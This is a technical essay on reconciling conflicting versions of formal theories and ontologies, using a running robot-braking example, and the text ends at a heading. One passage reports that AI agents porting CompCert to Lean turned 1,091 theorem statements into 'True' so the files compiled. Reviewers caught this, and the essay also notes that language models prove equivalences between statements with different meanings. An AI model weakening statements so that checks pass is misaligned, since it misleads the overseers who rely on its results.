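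In another form of isolation, each module's owner checks it separately, and the modules exchange only theorem statements with their assumptions. OpenTheory, the project behind this work, has a package format for this exchange. Hurd's *Composable Packages for Higher Order Logic Theories* defines a theory package as a set of assumptions Γ, a set of theorems Δ, and a proof that Δ follows from Γ. In effect, for any meaning of the input symbols that satisfies Γ, some meaning of the newly defined symbols makes Δ true. Symbols that occur only inside the proof remain local, so they cannot clash with another package's symbols.

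When a program joins two packages, it uses the theorems of the first to discharge assumptions of the second, and the combined package keeps any remaining assumptions. The two packages must not define the same symbol. Otherwise, as Hurd notes, one could define c as true and the other as false, and the combination would prove that true equals false.

For the robot, the speed package would contain the assumption b = 4 and the theorem that the robot stops from 2 m/s within 0.5 m. If the engineer matched the package's b to the b in Braking 2, the program would search for a proof of b = 4, find none, and leave it in the combined package's list of assumptions, where a reviewer could see it next to b = 2. This is safer than importing the 0.5 m result without its assumption, and it doesn't require the speed module's owner to upgrade.

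According to OpenTheory, HOL Light, HOL4 and ProofPower can read and write its packages, and Isabelle can read them. Lean is not listed, but a Lean author can get much the same effect by leaving b as a variable and stating "if b = 4" in the theorem.

### Doubts about copies and dependent types

Some Lean users doubt that nested copies could work in Lean. Morrison said that there was no plan to keep Lake's single-version rule forever. This surprised Li, who had understood that npm's approach was not feasible for proofs in dependently typed languages. Nobody in the discussion answered Li's point.

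The doubt is reasonable because types in a dependently typed language such as Lean can contain values and functions. For example, a type of speeds from which the robot stops within 0.8 m would depend on the definition of stopping distance. With two copies of Braking, there would be two such types, and an author would need a proof to convert a speed from one to the other. Every type and theorem built on them would need similar conversions. JavaScript doesn't have this problem because it does not check declared types, so an object from one copy often works with the other if it has the right fields.

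These problems make copies inconvenient but not unsound. Dvořák (2022), in *libraries, different version of mathlib*, asked what would prevent a proof of a false statement if a project used two libraries built on different versions of Mathlib. Others expected Lean to reject the duplicate names, or the package manager to pick one version, but nobody reported trying it. If a tool renamed one copy consistently, the definitions in the two copies could not contradict each other, because definitions are conservative extensions.

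### Two theories of one floor

The software analogy fails when the duplicated theory makes claims about the world. Two versions of a library can run side by side, each doing what its callers expect. If two versions of a theory give different decelerations for the same robot on the same floor, they cannot both be true, even if a tool keeps their names separate.

The rule about private dependencies does not solve this problem. In their 2023 proposal, Rust's developers show how to repair an interface that accidentally exposes another library's error type by wrapping the error in a new type that belongs to the package. The speed module's author could similarly replace "the stopping distance at 2 m/s is at most 0.5 m" with "after a stop command at 2 m/s, the robot moves at most 0.5 m". The new theorem mentions only position, speed and time, so Braking 1 would count as a private dependency.

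Suppose the scanner module's author does the same. The new scanner theorem is that the robot does not hit the obstacle if it moves at most 0.8 m after the scanner triggers. The module still uses Braking 2 privately to calculate that the scanner must stay on for 1 s while a robot stops from 2 m/s. Each module now has its own copy, neither interface mentions Braking, and all four of the resolver's steps would succeed. The two theorems together prove "no contact", because 0.5 is less than 0.8. But if version 2 is accurate, the robot moves 1.0 m and hits the obstacle.

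If the engineer loaded both copies into one specification, with the axioms that connect them to the robot's motion, a consistency check would find a contradiction, because one copy implies that the robot moves 0.5 m and the other that it moves 1.0 m. But if the modules exchange only their theorems, without the assumptions behind them, the interfaces are consistent even though the certificate depends on a false premise inside the speed module. The engineer could assign that premise a failure probability, but only after learning that the certificate depends on it.

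Pure mathematics does not have this problem. Suppose the two modules privately use different versions of a mathematics library, one of which defines 1/0 as 0 and the other as 1. Each convention is an arbitrary choice about what a symbol means, and neither implies anything about robots. If a module's theorem does not mention division, it is true whichever convention its proof used. HOL theories are usually of this kind, and Hurd's advice for a well-designed package includes "No axioms", meaning no assumptions about the symbols it defines. An author writing a braking theory cannot follow that advice in full, because they can define stopping distance as v²/(2b) but must get the robot's actual deceleration from a brake test.

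For a safety specification, the rule therefore has to cover axioms as well as symbols. A module can safely keep a private copy of a theory if its interface theorems depend only on the theory's definitions. If a theorem also depends on a claim about the world, the module's interface has to state that claim in vocabulary the other modules share. The speed theorem would become "if this robot's deceleration is at least 4 m/s², it moves at most 0.5 m after a stop command at 2 m/s". The engineer would then have to show that the condition holds, but the measurement behind version 2 contradicts it.

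Isolation is the right remedy when two versions turn out to describe different things. If the speed module's team tested the brakes on a dry floor and the scanner module's team tested them on a wet one, 4 m/s² and 2 m/s² could both be correct. The two decelerations should then have separate, permanent names, such as b_dry and b_wet. Ontology builders use contexts for a similar purpose. The specification would still have to state which kind of floor the robot drives on, and a warehouse whose floor is sometimes wet would need a proof that holds with b_wet.

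## Translating between versions

Isolation leaves the robot with two stopping distances and no way to compare them. Translation makes them comparable when the versions describe the same facts in different terms.

### Theory morphisms

A theory morphism maps every symbol of a source theory to an expression of a target theory so that every axiom of the source, once mapped, is provable in the target. *A Scalable Module System* (2011) calls a mapping of symbols a signature morphism, and reserves "theory morphism" for one that also maps theorems to theorems. For example, one axiom of the theory of monoids is x∘e = x, where e is the neutral element. If ∘ becomes addition and e becomes 0, the axiom becomes x + 0 = x, which is provable in arithmetic. Multiplication and 1 also work. Addition and 1 give x + 1 = x, which is false, so that mapping is only a signature morphism.

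Theorems carry over because a proof is built from axioms by logical steps. *A Foundational View on Integration Problems* (Rabe, Kohlhase and Sacerdoti Coen, 2011) makes this explicit by requiring a morphism to map each axiom to a proof. To translate a theorem, a program replaces every symbol in its proof with the assigned expression and every use of an old axiom with the assigned proof. The logical steps don't change, since they are valid whatever the symbols mean, so the result is a complete proof from the new axioms alone. The engineer therefore needs to prove each old axiom only once, however many theorems the old modules contain.

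The table shows three ways to map version 1 of Braking to version 2, where b = 2. In each case, the speed module's theorem starts as "dist(2) is at most 0.5 m", where dist(v) is the stopping distance from speed v.

| Mapping from version 1 to version 2 | The axiom b = 4 becomes | Provable? | The 0.5 m theorem becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| b to b, dist(v) to dist(v) | b = 4 | No | (does not carry over) |
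| b to 2b, dist(v) to dist(v)/2 | 2b = 4 | Yes | dist(2) is at most 1.0 m |
| b to 4, dist(v) to v²/8 | 4 = 4 | Yes | 4/8 is at most 0.5 |

The second mapping also has to preserve the definition of stopping distance. It turns the old definition into dist(v)/2 = v²/(2·2b), which is version 2's definition with both sides halved. The mapping is therefore a theory morphism, and it expresses that the version 2 distance is twice the version 1 distance. The translated theorem gives a bound of 1.0 m, but the scanner theorem requires at most 0.8 m, so the "no contact" claim no longer has a proof. Translating the scanner module into version 1 gives the same result. Its condition becomes "2·dist(2) is at most 0.8 m", which limits the version 1 distance to 0.4 m, and the speed module can prove only a bound of 0.5 m.

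The third mapping passes every check but is useless, because the translated theorem is arithmetic that doesn't mention the robot. Rabe and colleagues call a translation safe if it preserves logical consequence, and faithful if it also preserves the intuitive meaning. Their example is set theory, where 0 is the empty set and 1 is the set that contains 0, so "0 is an element of 1" is a theorem. A safe translation into another proof assistant can preserve this odd theorem and cause Hurd's duplicate theory problem, this time with the natural numbers.

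### When an axiom has no proof

Even if an old axiom has no proof after the mapping, most of the old theorems may still be usable. Rabe and colleagues define partial morphisms, which leave some symbols or axioms untranslated. A theorem carries over as usual if its proof does not need the untranslated parts. Otherwise the translated proof has gaps, which an automated prover can try to fill.

Two systems for rational numbers show how a proof can fail when it is translated between versions of a theory. In the first, division by zero gives a special undefined value, and a(b/c) = (ab)/c holds for all a, b and c. In the second, n/0 = 1, so the same law fails for a = 2 and c = 0, where the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. The second system can prove the law only for c ≠ 0. Most proofs that use the law involve a divisor already known to be nonzero, so a prover can usually repair them by substituting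 the restricted law.

The gap in the braking example is worse because no prover can fill it. Suppose the engineer keeps all the names and leaves b = 4 untranslated. The theorem that doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance still carries over, because its proof uses only the definition. The 0.5 m theorem does not, because its proof needs b = 4, which version 2 contradicts. When a prover fails to prove an axiom, an engineer should therefore find out whether the new version contradicts it.

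### Re-exporting what has not changed

Rust programmers use a simple form of translation when a new major release changes only part of a library. For example, the library libc gives Rust programs access to C's types and functions, including the popular type c_void. If a rarely used constant in libc 0.2 has the wrong type, correcting it is a breaking change, so the maintainers have to publish version 0.3. Although c_void is unchanged, Rust treats its 0.2 and 0.3 versions as unrelated types. Every library that exposes c_void then has to upgrade in a coordinated order. During one real upgrade of libc, the developers of the browser engine Servo had to coordinate changes to 52 libraries over three months.

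The "semver trick" avoids this. The maintainers publish one more release of the old series, 0.2.1, which depends on 0.3 and re-exports its c_void but keeps the old constant. Libraries on 0.2.1 and 0.3 can then exchange c_void values because both use the same type. Docs.rs' *semver-trick 0.2.1* (2017), the page for a small example package, shows that version 0.2.1 requires version 0.3 of the same package.

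A forwarding package, which re-exports symbols from another version, amounts to a morphism that maps each of those symbols to itself, so it needs no proofs. It cannot help with a type whose definition has changed. It can also be awkward for people who don't maintain the library. The user who started the forum thread *Patching multiple versions of a package in a workspace* had written a forwarding package to reconcile two versions of a database library, but found no way to make Cargo redirect a third.

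The maintainers of Braking could use the same trick if their formula for stopping distance took the deceleration as an input. Braking 1.1 would re-export the formula from version 2 and keep only its own value for the deceleration, b = 4. General theorems about the formula would then apply in both modules, and only the value of b would still conflict.

### Transporting proofs along an equivalence

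When a definition changes, somebody has to prove how the old and new forms correspond. The most convenient correspondence is an equivalence, a pair of functions that convert between the two forms and undo each other. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) describes PUMPKIN Pi, a Coq tool that uses an equivalence to rewrite proofs.

Their simplest example is a list type with two constructors, one for the empty list and one that puts an element in front of another list. If a maintainer swaps the order of the constructors, proofs by induction can break because they treat the cases in the old order. Even a short proof about reversing lists has six groups of commands, which allow 720 orders, and reordering them is not enough to repair it. PUMPKIN Pi therefore edits the underlying proof instead of the commands:

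1. It finds functions that convert old lists to new ones and back, and proves that each undoes the other.
2. It replaces the old constructors and the old induction principle with their new counterparts throughout the proof.
3. It turns the result into a suggested list of commands that a person can maintain.

The second step makes the method useful for a diamond conflict because, after a repair, the specification no longer needs the old version. An engineer could instead leave the old proofs alone and convert values wherever the two versions meet, but the specification would then still depend on both.

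A proof engineer at the company Galois used PUMPKIN Pi while verifying an implementation of the handshake in TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Learning the tool took time but helped later. The tool did not save time when the change added a new constructor. In that case, the old and new types are not equivalent until someone describes the additional cases separately. The repaired functions were also slower than handwritten ones.

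*Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (Plante, Paul and colleagues, 2026) has since explained mathematically why such repairs work. The matching constructors and induction principles that the tool needs amount to an algebra isomorphism, a reversible map that respects how each type builds its values. The two types can have different constructors. For example, binary numbers lack the unary constructor for "one more", but a function that adds one can take its place. The paper also shows that repair does not require univalence, an axiom under which equivalent types count as equal. This removes an obstacle to building a similar tool for Lean, whose logic is incompatible with that axiom.

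Many useful translations are weaker than equivalences. Cohen, Crance and Mahboubi (2023), in *Trocq*, consider infinite sums of non-negative numbers. Proofs are easier if infinity counts as a number, because every such sum then has a value. An author can prove in this extended system that the sum of u + v is the sum of u plus the sum of v, then carry the result back to sums whose value is finite. The two number systems are not equivalent, because infinity has no counterpart among the ordinary numbers. Trocq, a plugin for Coq, handles such cases by working out how much of an equivalence each proof requires.

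*A Transfer Tactic for Lean* (Chen and Raggi, 2026) presents a method for translating between number systems with a separate rule for each pair of operations. Some rules have conditions. For example, Lean's natural numbers cannot go below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 there but −2 in the integers, and the subtraction rule applies only when the result is not negative. Other translations work in only one direction. If an integer's square were 3, it would leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, but squares leave only 0, 1 or 4, so no such integer exists. The reverse inference, from equal remainders to equal integers, fails because 6 and 1 leave the same remainder. Chen and Raggi found the method most valuable for moving results into areas with few theorems of their own. A newly released theory of braking would be such an area.

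### A missing conversion

Unit conversions are among the simplest translations, since they usually multiply by a constant, but they are easy to forget. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to a missing factor of 4.45.

The orbiter used small thruster firings to remove the momentum that built up in its flywheels. A program on the ground calculated the effect of each firing and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to estimate the spacecraft's path. The interface documents required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a firing of 44.5 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 10, and the navigators read it as 10 newton-seconds. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected.

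Over the nine-month flight, the small errors put the spacecraft about 170 km lower than planned. It was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest point and could have survived at 80 km. NASA later estimated that its actual altitude was 57 km.

In effect, the navigators had mapped each number to itself when they should have multiplied it by 4.45. The interface documents stated the right unit, but a number in a file doesn't include its unit. NASA lists inadequate verification of the ground software among the contributing causes. Doppler tracking, which measures the spacecraft's speed from its radio signal, could have exposed the mistake. Estimates based only on Doppler data consistently put the path closer to Mars than the other estimates did, but the teams never resolved the difference. An engineer who converts between two versions of a theory can run the same kind of check by translating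 at least one measured value and comparing the result with the measurement.

### The Moonshine repositories

*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes a translation between two large Lean repositories. The formalized theorem relates the Monster, the largest sporadic finite simple group, to the j-invariant, a function that classifies elliptic curves. It states that an algebraic structure called V♮ has the Monster as its symmetry group, and that the sizes of its successive layers are the coefficients of j − 744. This explains why one coefficient of j, 196,884, is one more than 196,883, a number from the theory of the Monster.

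The two repositories already contained most of the necessary mathematics. One covered vertex operator algebras, such as V♮. The other, from the company AxiomMath, covered the classification of finite simple groups. AxiomMath had used newer versions of Lean and Mathlib, so Guu first had to migrate the vertex operator algebra repository to compatible versions.

After the migration, both repositories could run together, but their theorems were still about different objects. Each had its own version of the Griess algebra, which links V♮ to the Monster, with different coordinates, bases, quotient types and representatives. Guu constructed a map between the two versions and proved that it was an equivalence and preserved the algebra's product and its bilinear form, which assigns a number to each pair of elements. Guu could then transfer the required statement about a subgroup from one version to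 the other and complete the proof.

Lean accepted the result, but Guu argues that a successful build does not show that the meaning was preserved. Suppose a library defines "prime" to mean a prime number greater than 3. The theorem that every "prime" leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6 is then correct, but a reader who trusts the name will wrongly apply it to 2 and 3. An update could introduce such a restriction without stopping any later proof from compiling. Ilin gives a similar warning about upgrades to Lean Pool.

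Guu makes the same point about equivalences, because a map is known to preserve only the properties somebody has proved it preserves. Doubling every real number, for instance, preserves addition and order but not multiplication. Doubling the robot's stopping distances preserves their order but changes which are less than the scanner's 0.8 m. Whether a map is good enough depends on the claims people will make with it.

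Guu concludes that users must rely on expert maintainers to review each change and explain its consequences, because few users could repeat the review themselves. That may be too pessimistic for a safety claim. Guu points out that the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only positive integers, addition, exponentiation and equality, so readers can inspect it quickly even though its proof is enormous. An engineer can get some of this benefit by stating "no contact" in terms of position and time and keeping stopping distance out of the final claim, although experts would still need to review the world model.

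### Avoiding a translation between two accounts of C

A general translation can take more work than it is worth. The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, had proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that its C code met its specification. The proof covered about 9,500 lines of C but not the machine code compiled from them, and a compiler error could make the two behave differently. CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq, seemed to offer a way to rule out such errors.

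Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, compiled seL4 with CompCert and found the result "unsatisfactory". Combining the two projects would have formed a diamond with a theory of C at the bottom, but each project had its own formal account of C. The accounts might differ, especially where kernel developers deliberately break the C standard to control hardware. The logics of Coq, which CompCert uses, and Isabelle/HOL, which seL4 uses, are also not directly compatible. Because the seL4 account translates most of each program directly into Isabelle's own logic, the team would have needed a new equivalence proof for every program.

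They decided to prove a more direct result about this one program:

1. They kept the Isabelle model of the C code on which the existing seL4 proof relied.
2. They compiled the kernel with GCC, an ordinary unverified compiler, and used a tool in HOL4 to derive a logical description of the resulting 11,736 machine instructions.
3. They converted both descriptions into one simple language of control-flow graphs, and used automated solvers to prove that the machine code does only what the C model allows.

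This made CompCert's account of C unnecessary. The seL4 model no longer had to agree with the C standard, as long as the machine code agreed with the model. At GCC's first optimisation level, the proof covered every C function in the earlier verification, but not the assembly code or the direct hardware accesses. Trustworthy Systems, the group that continues this work, explains on its page *Proving compilation correctness* that the tools use the same C model as the earlier proof "so that the proofs compose". The group has since built a version for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

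If a safety claim needs only one bound, for one robot at one speed, an engineer with two large theories of braking may find it easier to prove that bound directly in the chosen version than to translate a whole module.

### Auditing the mapping

With AI, large translations take much less work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CompCert4Lean* that one expert directing AI agents moved the core of CompCert from Rocq (formerly Coq) to Lean in about six weeks. The first verified version of CompCert had taken about three person-years. The port keeps CompCert's semantics for C, so it would not remove the possible mismatch with seL4.

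The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. The files compiled, but when other agents compared them with the original, they found that 1,091 theorem statements had become "True", which Lean can prove in one step. The reviewers caught these errors before the main proof work began, and the agents then proved all 4,908 recorded obligations. No theorem shows that the Lean and Rocq versions match. The evidence for a match is source reviews and tests, including identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs.

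Requiring a proof that each old statement is equivalent to its translation would not have caught the error, because every theorem is equivalent to "True". In Lean, for example, "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are provably equivalent, since each can be proved. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) tested four prompts and found that, under two of them, a language model proved both directions of the equivalence for about two in five pairs of statements with different meanings.

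Their remedy is a program that reads the finished proof and accepts it only if the proof turns one statement into the other through permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic or applying an equation from the library. The program accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and, with the best prompt, 330 of 407 equivalent ones. The check still depends on a correct original, because a translation that copies an error will pass.

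For a small theory such as Braking, a reviewer can and should read the whole mapping, whether an engineer or a program proposed it. The reviewer should look for physical quantities that have become constants, as in the mapping that replaced b with 4. They should also check that every symbol in the safety claim maps to itself, because otherwise the mapping could turn "no contact" into a different claim that happens to be provable.

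### Differences of definition and of fact

Requiring shared symbols to keep their meaning also shows which conflicts translation can settle. So far, Braking has related stopping distance only to speed and deceleration. Suppose both versions also contain the axiom that a robot moves exactly dist(v) after a stop command at speed v. The robot's movement belongs to a theory that every module shares, so it must map to itself. Under the doubling map, the version 1 axiom becomes "the robot moves dist(v)/2", which contradicts the version 2 axiom that it moves the full dist(v). The doubling map therefore works for the formula alone but fails once the formula describes a robot's movement.

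The result would be different if version 2 had kept b = 4 and redefined stopping distance as v²/b to include a safety margin. The version 2 distance would again be twice the version 1 distance, but version 2 would contain the axiom that the robot moves half the stopping distance, which is what the version 1 axiom becomes when translated. Every theorem would carry over, and both teams would agree that a robot moving at 2 m/s stops after 0.5 m. In the original example, the teams disagree about how far the robot moves, so they need another brake test.

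## What ontology alignment shows about mappings and imports

Ontology builders have long experience of joining theories that disagree about the world. An ontology is a theory of the kinds of things in a domain, called classes, and the relations between them. A typical axiom is "every lymphokine is a protein" (lymphokines are signalling molecules from immune cells), and a program called a reasoner derives what follows from the axioms. Anyone who wants to use two organisations' ontologies of overlapping domains has to work out which classes correspond. This is called alignment, and each correspondence is a mapping. Such a mapping needs less support than a theory morphism because it only equates two classes and doesn't require proving one ontology's axioms in the other.

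### Importing two versions

Many ontologies are written in OWL 2, the Web Ontology Language. Under the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) structural specification for OWL 2, an ontology can have two identifiers that look like web addresses, one for the whole series of versions and one for a single release. Importing Braking by its series identifier loads whichever release is current when a tool loads the file, while importing it by its version identifier pins that release.

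A maintainer can also label a release as compatible or incompatible with an earlier one. The specification advises that an ontology and its direct and indirect imports should not include two versions from the same series, or two ontologies labelled as incompatible. But "should not" is only a strong recommendation in W3C standards, so a file that violates it is still valid OWL. A tool that loads both versions of Braking combines all their axioms. A symbol's identifier does not normally include a version, so the two decelerations merge, as they do in Clear under the tag "Braking". The incompatibility label does not affect the reasoner because it is an annotation, which has no logical meaning in OWL. An engineer therefore needs a separate program to check the labels.

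### Releases without copied axioms

The versioning principle of the OBO Foundry, a community that coordinates open biomedical ontologies, requires every official release to have a unique version identifier and to remain permanently available in unaltered form. This helps users record which version they have, but it does not prevent versions from mixing. Most OBO ontologies are released by default in a "full" form that includes a copy of every imported axiom. If an anatomy ontology and a disease ontology contain copies of the same cell ontology from different years, anyone who merges the two gets both versions of the cell ontology without importing either.

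OBO handles this problem with "base" releases. OBO Academy's *The Base File Specification (DRAFT)* permits only axioms whose subject is an entity the ontology itself defines. "Every neuron is a cell" can appear in the base release of the ontology that defines neurons, but statements about cells in general have to come from the cell ontology. Developers of ontology collections combine the latest base releases, so each collection contains only one copy of each theory. This practice is a form of agreement, and OBO Academy says its purpose is to avoid conflicting versions.

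The format would suit safety modules. A base release of the speed module would leave out b = 4, and the assembled specification would take its deceleration from whichever version of Braking the engineer had chosen. However, a change to the format in March 2023 created a gap. Earlier base releases followed the editors' own file, without anything a reasoner had added. The recommended procedure now has three main steps:

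1. Merge the ontology with everything it imports.
2. Let a reasoner add the class relations that follow.
3. Remove the axioms whose subjects belong to other ontologies.

The third step keeps a conclusion about one of the ontology's own classes even if it removes an imported axiom that the conclusion depends on. If the imported ontology later changes, the conclusion may become false, and the file doesn't record what it depended on. The speed module's 0.5 m theorem has the same defect. For a specification, it is safer to use the older form and run the reasoner after assembly.

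OBO's editors are still settling such questions. In April 2026, OBO Foundry (2026) announced that it had finalised guidelines on standards for each release type and on when to import a whole ontology.

### How two mappings can empty a class

Mappings can cause conflicts even when every import is up to date. Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2011), in *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*, give an example from two medical ontologies, the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA) and the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCI). Three axioms matter:

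1. In FMA, every lymphokine is a protein.
2. In NCI, every therapeutic lymphokine is a pharmacologic substance.
3. In NCI, nothing is both a pharmacologic substance and a protein.

One mapping between the two ontologies equates "protein" in FMA with "protein" in NCI, and another equates FMA's "lymphokine" with NCI's "therapeutic lymphokine". Both look reasonable, but they make every lymphokine both a protein (by axiom 1 and the first mapping) and a pharmacologic substance (by axiom 2 and the second mapping). Axiom 3 rules out anything being both, so there can be no lymphokines.

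A class is unsatisfiable if it cannot have any members, and an ontology is coherent if it has no unsatisfiable classes. An incoherent ontology can still be consistent. If the class of lymphokines is unsatisfiable, for example, the axioms can all be true as long as no lymphokines exist. The reasoner will find no contradiction until someone records a lymphokine, and then every sentence becomes provable. Before that, any claim about all lymphokines is vacuously true, just as a safety claim about every obstacle a scanner detects is vacuously true if the scanner never detects one.

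Axiom 3 is more likely to be wrong than the second mapping. The second mapping is doubtful, since not every lymphokine is a medicine, but weakening it to "every therapeutic lymphokine is a lymphokine" doesn't resolve the conflict. A therapeutic lymphokine is then still both a protein and a pharmacologic substance, so that class remains empty. Insulin is a protein and a drug, so the two classes overlap in reality, whatever NCI's editors meant by keeping them apart. A program that can only delete mappings can't correct the axiom.

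### Three medical ontologies

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues measured how often this happens in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which joins more than a hundred medical vocabularies. Its curators use text-matching programs and expert review to give entities with the same meaning a common identifier. Using the 2009 edition, the team treated two entities from different sources as equivalent if they shared an identifier, and tested FMA, NCI and the large clinical terminology SNOMED CT. None of the three had an unsatisfiable class on its own.

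| Ontologies joined | Mappings | Unsatisfiable classes before repair | Mappings deleted | Unsatisfiable classes after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMA and NCI | 3,024 | 5,015 | 570 (19%) | 2 |
| FMA and SNOMED CT | 9,072 | 16,764 | 4,077 (45%) | 44 |
| SNOMED CT and NCI | 19,622 | 76,025 | 13,358 (68%) | 0 |

In the worst case, the mappings meant that about a fifth of the classes in the two ontologies could have no members. Experts had reviewed these mappings, but UMLS's checks relied mainly on broad categories such as "anatomy" and "chemicals and drugs", and made little use of the ontologies' axioms.

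A reasoner needed almost 70 hours to process FMA and NCI together, so the team looked for a pattern of errors that it could detect by checking each ontology separately. Two mappings conflict if one class contains another in the first ontology but the classes they map to cannot share members in the second. The lymphokine example fits this pattern. The search found 300 conflicting pairs of mappings between FMA and NCI and 34,628 between SNOMED CT and NCI.

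### How repair chooses what to delete

Mapping repair means removing mappings until the joined ontology is coherent. The program must remove at least one mapping from each conflicting set, and it tries to keep the ones most likely to be right. UMLS does not rate its mappings, so Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues estimated the confidence of each one as roughly the share of related classes that also have mappings. If two classes correspond, the classes closely related to them should mostly correspond too.

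For example, UMLS equates both "upper extremity" and "arm" in NCI with both "upper limb" and "arm" in FMA. That gives four mappings, and any two that share a class conflict, because they equate two classes that one of the ontologies keeps separate. To resolve all four conflicts, the program can delete one of two pairs:

- "Upper extremity" with "arm" (confidence 0.06) and "arm" with "upper limb" (0.30).
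- "Upper extremity" with "upper limb" and "arm" with "arm".

It deletes the first pair because its total confidence, 0.36, is lower. Here the result is clearly right, since "arm" now corresponds to "arm".

Much of the work on repairing mappings between ontologies has been done with two tools, LogMap and ALCOMO. LogMap finds mappings itself, and detects and repairs unsatisfiable classes as it searches (Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau, *LogMap*). ALCOMO repairs a finished set of mappings from any source. Repair can make a great difference to systems that match mainly on names. OAEI's *Mapping repair in the large biomedical ontologies* (2012) reports that ServOMap's mappings between FMA and NCI left 48,743 classes unsatisfiable, or 27% of the total, and that 9 remained after repair with ALCOMO.

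These counts do not show that the surviving mappings are correct or that the deleted ones were wrong, since deleting every mapping would also leave no unsatisfiable classes. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues call their procedure "rather aggressive", and they had not yet asked medical experts to judge the deletions. A repair that removes 68% of the mappings between two terminologies may remove many correct ones.

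The two unsatisfiable classes that remained between FMA and NCI show why. One is the visceral pleura, the membrane that covers the lungs. NCI places it in a lung but also classifies it as pleural tissue, which can be located only in the thoracic cavity. In FMA, a lung is material, the thoracic cavity is an immaterial space, and nothing is both. The membrane would therefore have to be in a place that is both. The mappings for the pleura, the lung and the cavity are all correct, so the conflict is between the ontologies themselves. For such cases the team built a tool that proposes changes to the sources, such as removing or revising NCI's rule about pleural tissue, and leaves the decision to an expert.

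In *Towards annotating potential incoherences in BioPortal mappings*, Faria, Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues propose using the same repair tools to label mappings that might cause an error, rather than delete them. They ran the tools on mappings between 19 pairs of ontologies in BioPortal, a biomedical repository. Labels warn users about a conflict and preserve the evidence of it, which deletion would remove.

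### New relations inside one source

A mapping can also do harm without emptying any class. UMLS equates "joint structure" in SNOMED CT with both "joint" and "set of joints" in FMA, which implies that a joint is the same thing as a set of joints, although the two are separate classes in FMA. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore propose the conservativity principle, which says that mappings should not create new relations between the classes of either source. This applies the idea of a conservative extension to alignment. A mapping that merged the decelerations of a full and an empty robot would violate the principle, even if the two values happened to be equal.

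Kent (2011), in *Semantic Integration in the IFF*, makes a similar point about any map between two vocabularies. If "joint" and "set of joints" both become "joint structure", the sentence "joints are sets of joints" becomes "joint structures are joint structures", which is provable. Anyone who accepts the map is therefore committed to the original sentence. Kent calls the theory enlarged by such sentences the mapping closure.

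In general, checking for conservative extensions is too slow for large ontologies. It becomes easy if every mapping equates a class from one source with a class from the other, and the test considers only one source together with the mappings. A violation then occurs exactly when two classes in that source map to the same class in the other and the first source doesn't already treat them as equivalent. This shortcut found 9,080 conflicting mappings between SNOMED CT and NCI. But it ignores the axioms of the second source, which can also create new relations. After Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues repaired every unsatisfiable class, joining FMA and SNOMED CT still produced 973 new relations between FMA classes and 586 between SNOMED CT classes.

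Some of those relations may be true, so a reviewer has to read each one. OAEI (2025) warns that a violation can be a false positive, because two ontologies together may imply a correct conclusion that neither implies alone. In its tests on ontologies about academic conferences, one of the most frequent violations relates invited speakers to conference participants, which seems right, while another relates records of attendance to cities, which can't be right.

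OBO's proposed no-modification principle makes the same idea a social rule. Anyone who republishes an ontology should leave its class hierarchy as released. The exceptions are subsets, axioms that link to another ontology, and changes the original authors approve. The last exception would be useful for a safety specification. If joining two modules created a new relation between symbols in the scanner module, that module's owner would have to accept it before any proof could use it.

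### Accuracy and coherence in the 2025 evaluation

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching systems since 2004. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 systems. Two of the tests measured coherence as well as accuracy. In the anatomy test, systems matched an ontology of human anatomy with one of mouse anatomy. In the conference test, they aligned every pair of seven ontologies, for 21 tasks in all. The accuracy score is an F-measure, which combines precision (the share of a system's mappings that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct mappings that it found), and a perfect score is 1.

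| System | Anatomy: accuracy | Anatomy: coherent? | Conference: accuracy | Conference: incoherent results, of 21 | Conference: conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.941 | No | 0.63 | 9 | 90 |
| Agent-OM | 0.920 | No | 0.61 | 8 | 101 |
| ALIN | 0.912 | No | 0.65 | 7 | 111 |
| LogMapLLM | 0.899 | Yes | (did not take part) | | |
| MDMapper | 0.889 | No | 0.58 | 3 | 81 |
| LogMap | 0.881 | Yes | 0.64 | 0 | 21 |
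| LSMatch | 0.761 | No | 0.55 | 0 | 2 |

The three most accurate systems on anatomy all produced incoherent results. Matcha's precision was 0.951, so only about 73 of its 1,485 mappings were wrong, but precision does not measure the effects of those errors. In the conference test, "rejected paper" was among the classes that mappings most often made empty, so any rule about rejected papers would be vacuous.

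A system can produce coherent mappings with little loss of accuracy. In the conference test, LogMap was within 0.01 of the best score and produced no incoherent results. The gap was wider in the anatomy test, though repair is not the only difference between the systems. A system can also avoid conflicts by proposing few mappings. LSMatch had only two conservativity violations in the conference test but found 41% of the correct mappings.

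Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues describe a plateau in performance, with little substantial progress among the leading systems. Developers also have limited incentive to work on coherence. After the 2012 campaign, Jiménez-Ruiz, Meilicke and colleagues noted in *Evaluating Mapping Repair Systems with Large Biomedical Ontologies* that many matching systems neglected repair. Most of the systems in the table still produce incoherent results. The OAEI (2026) track list for the following campaign includes anatomy but leaves out the conference test, the one that counted violations of both principles.

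### Language models as matchers and judges

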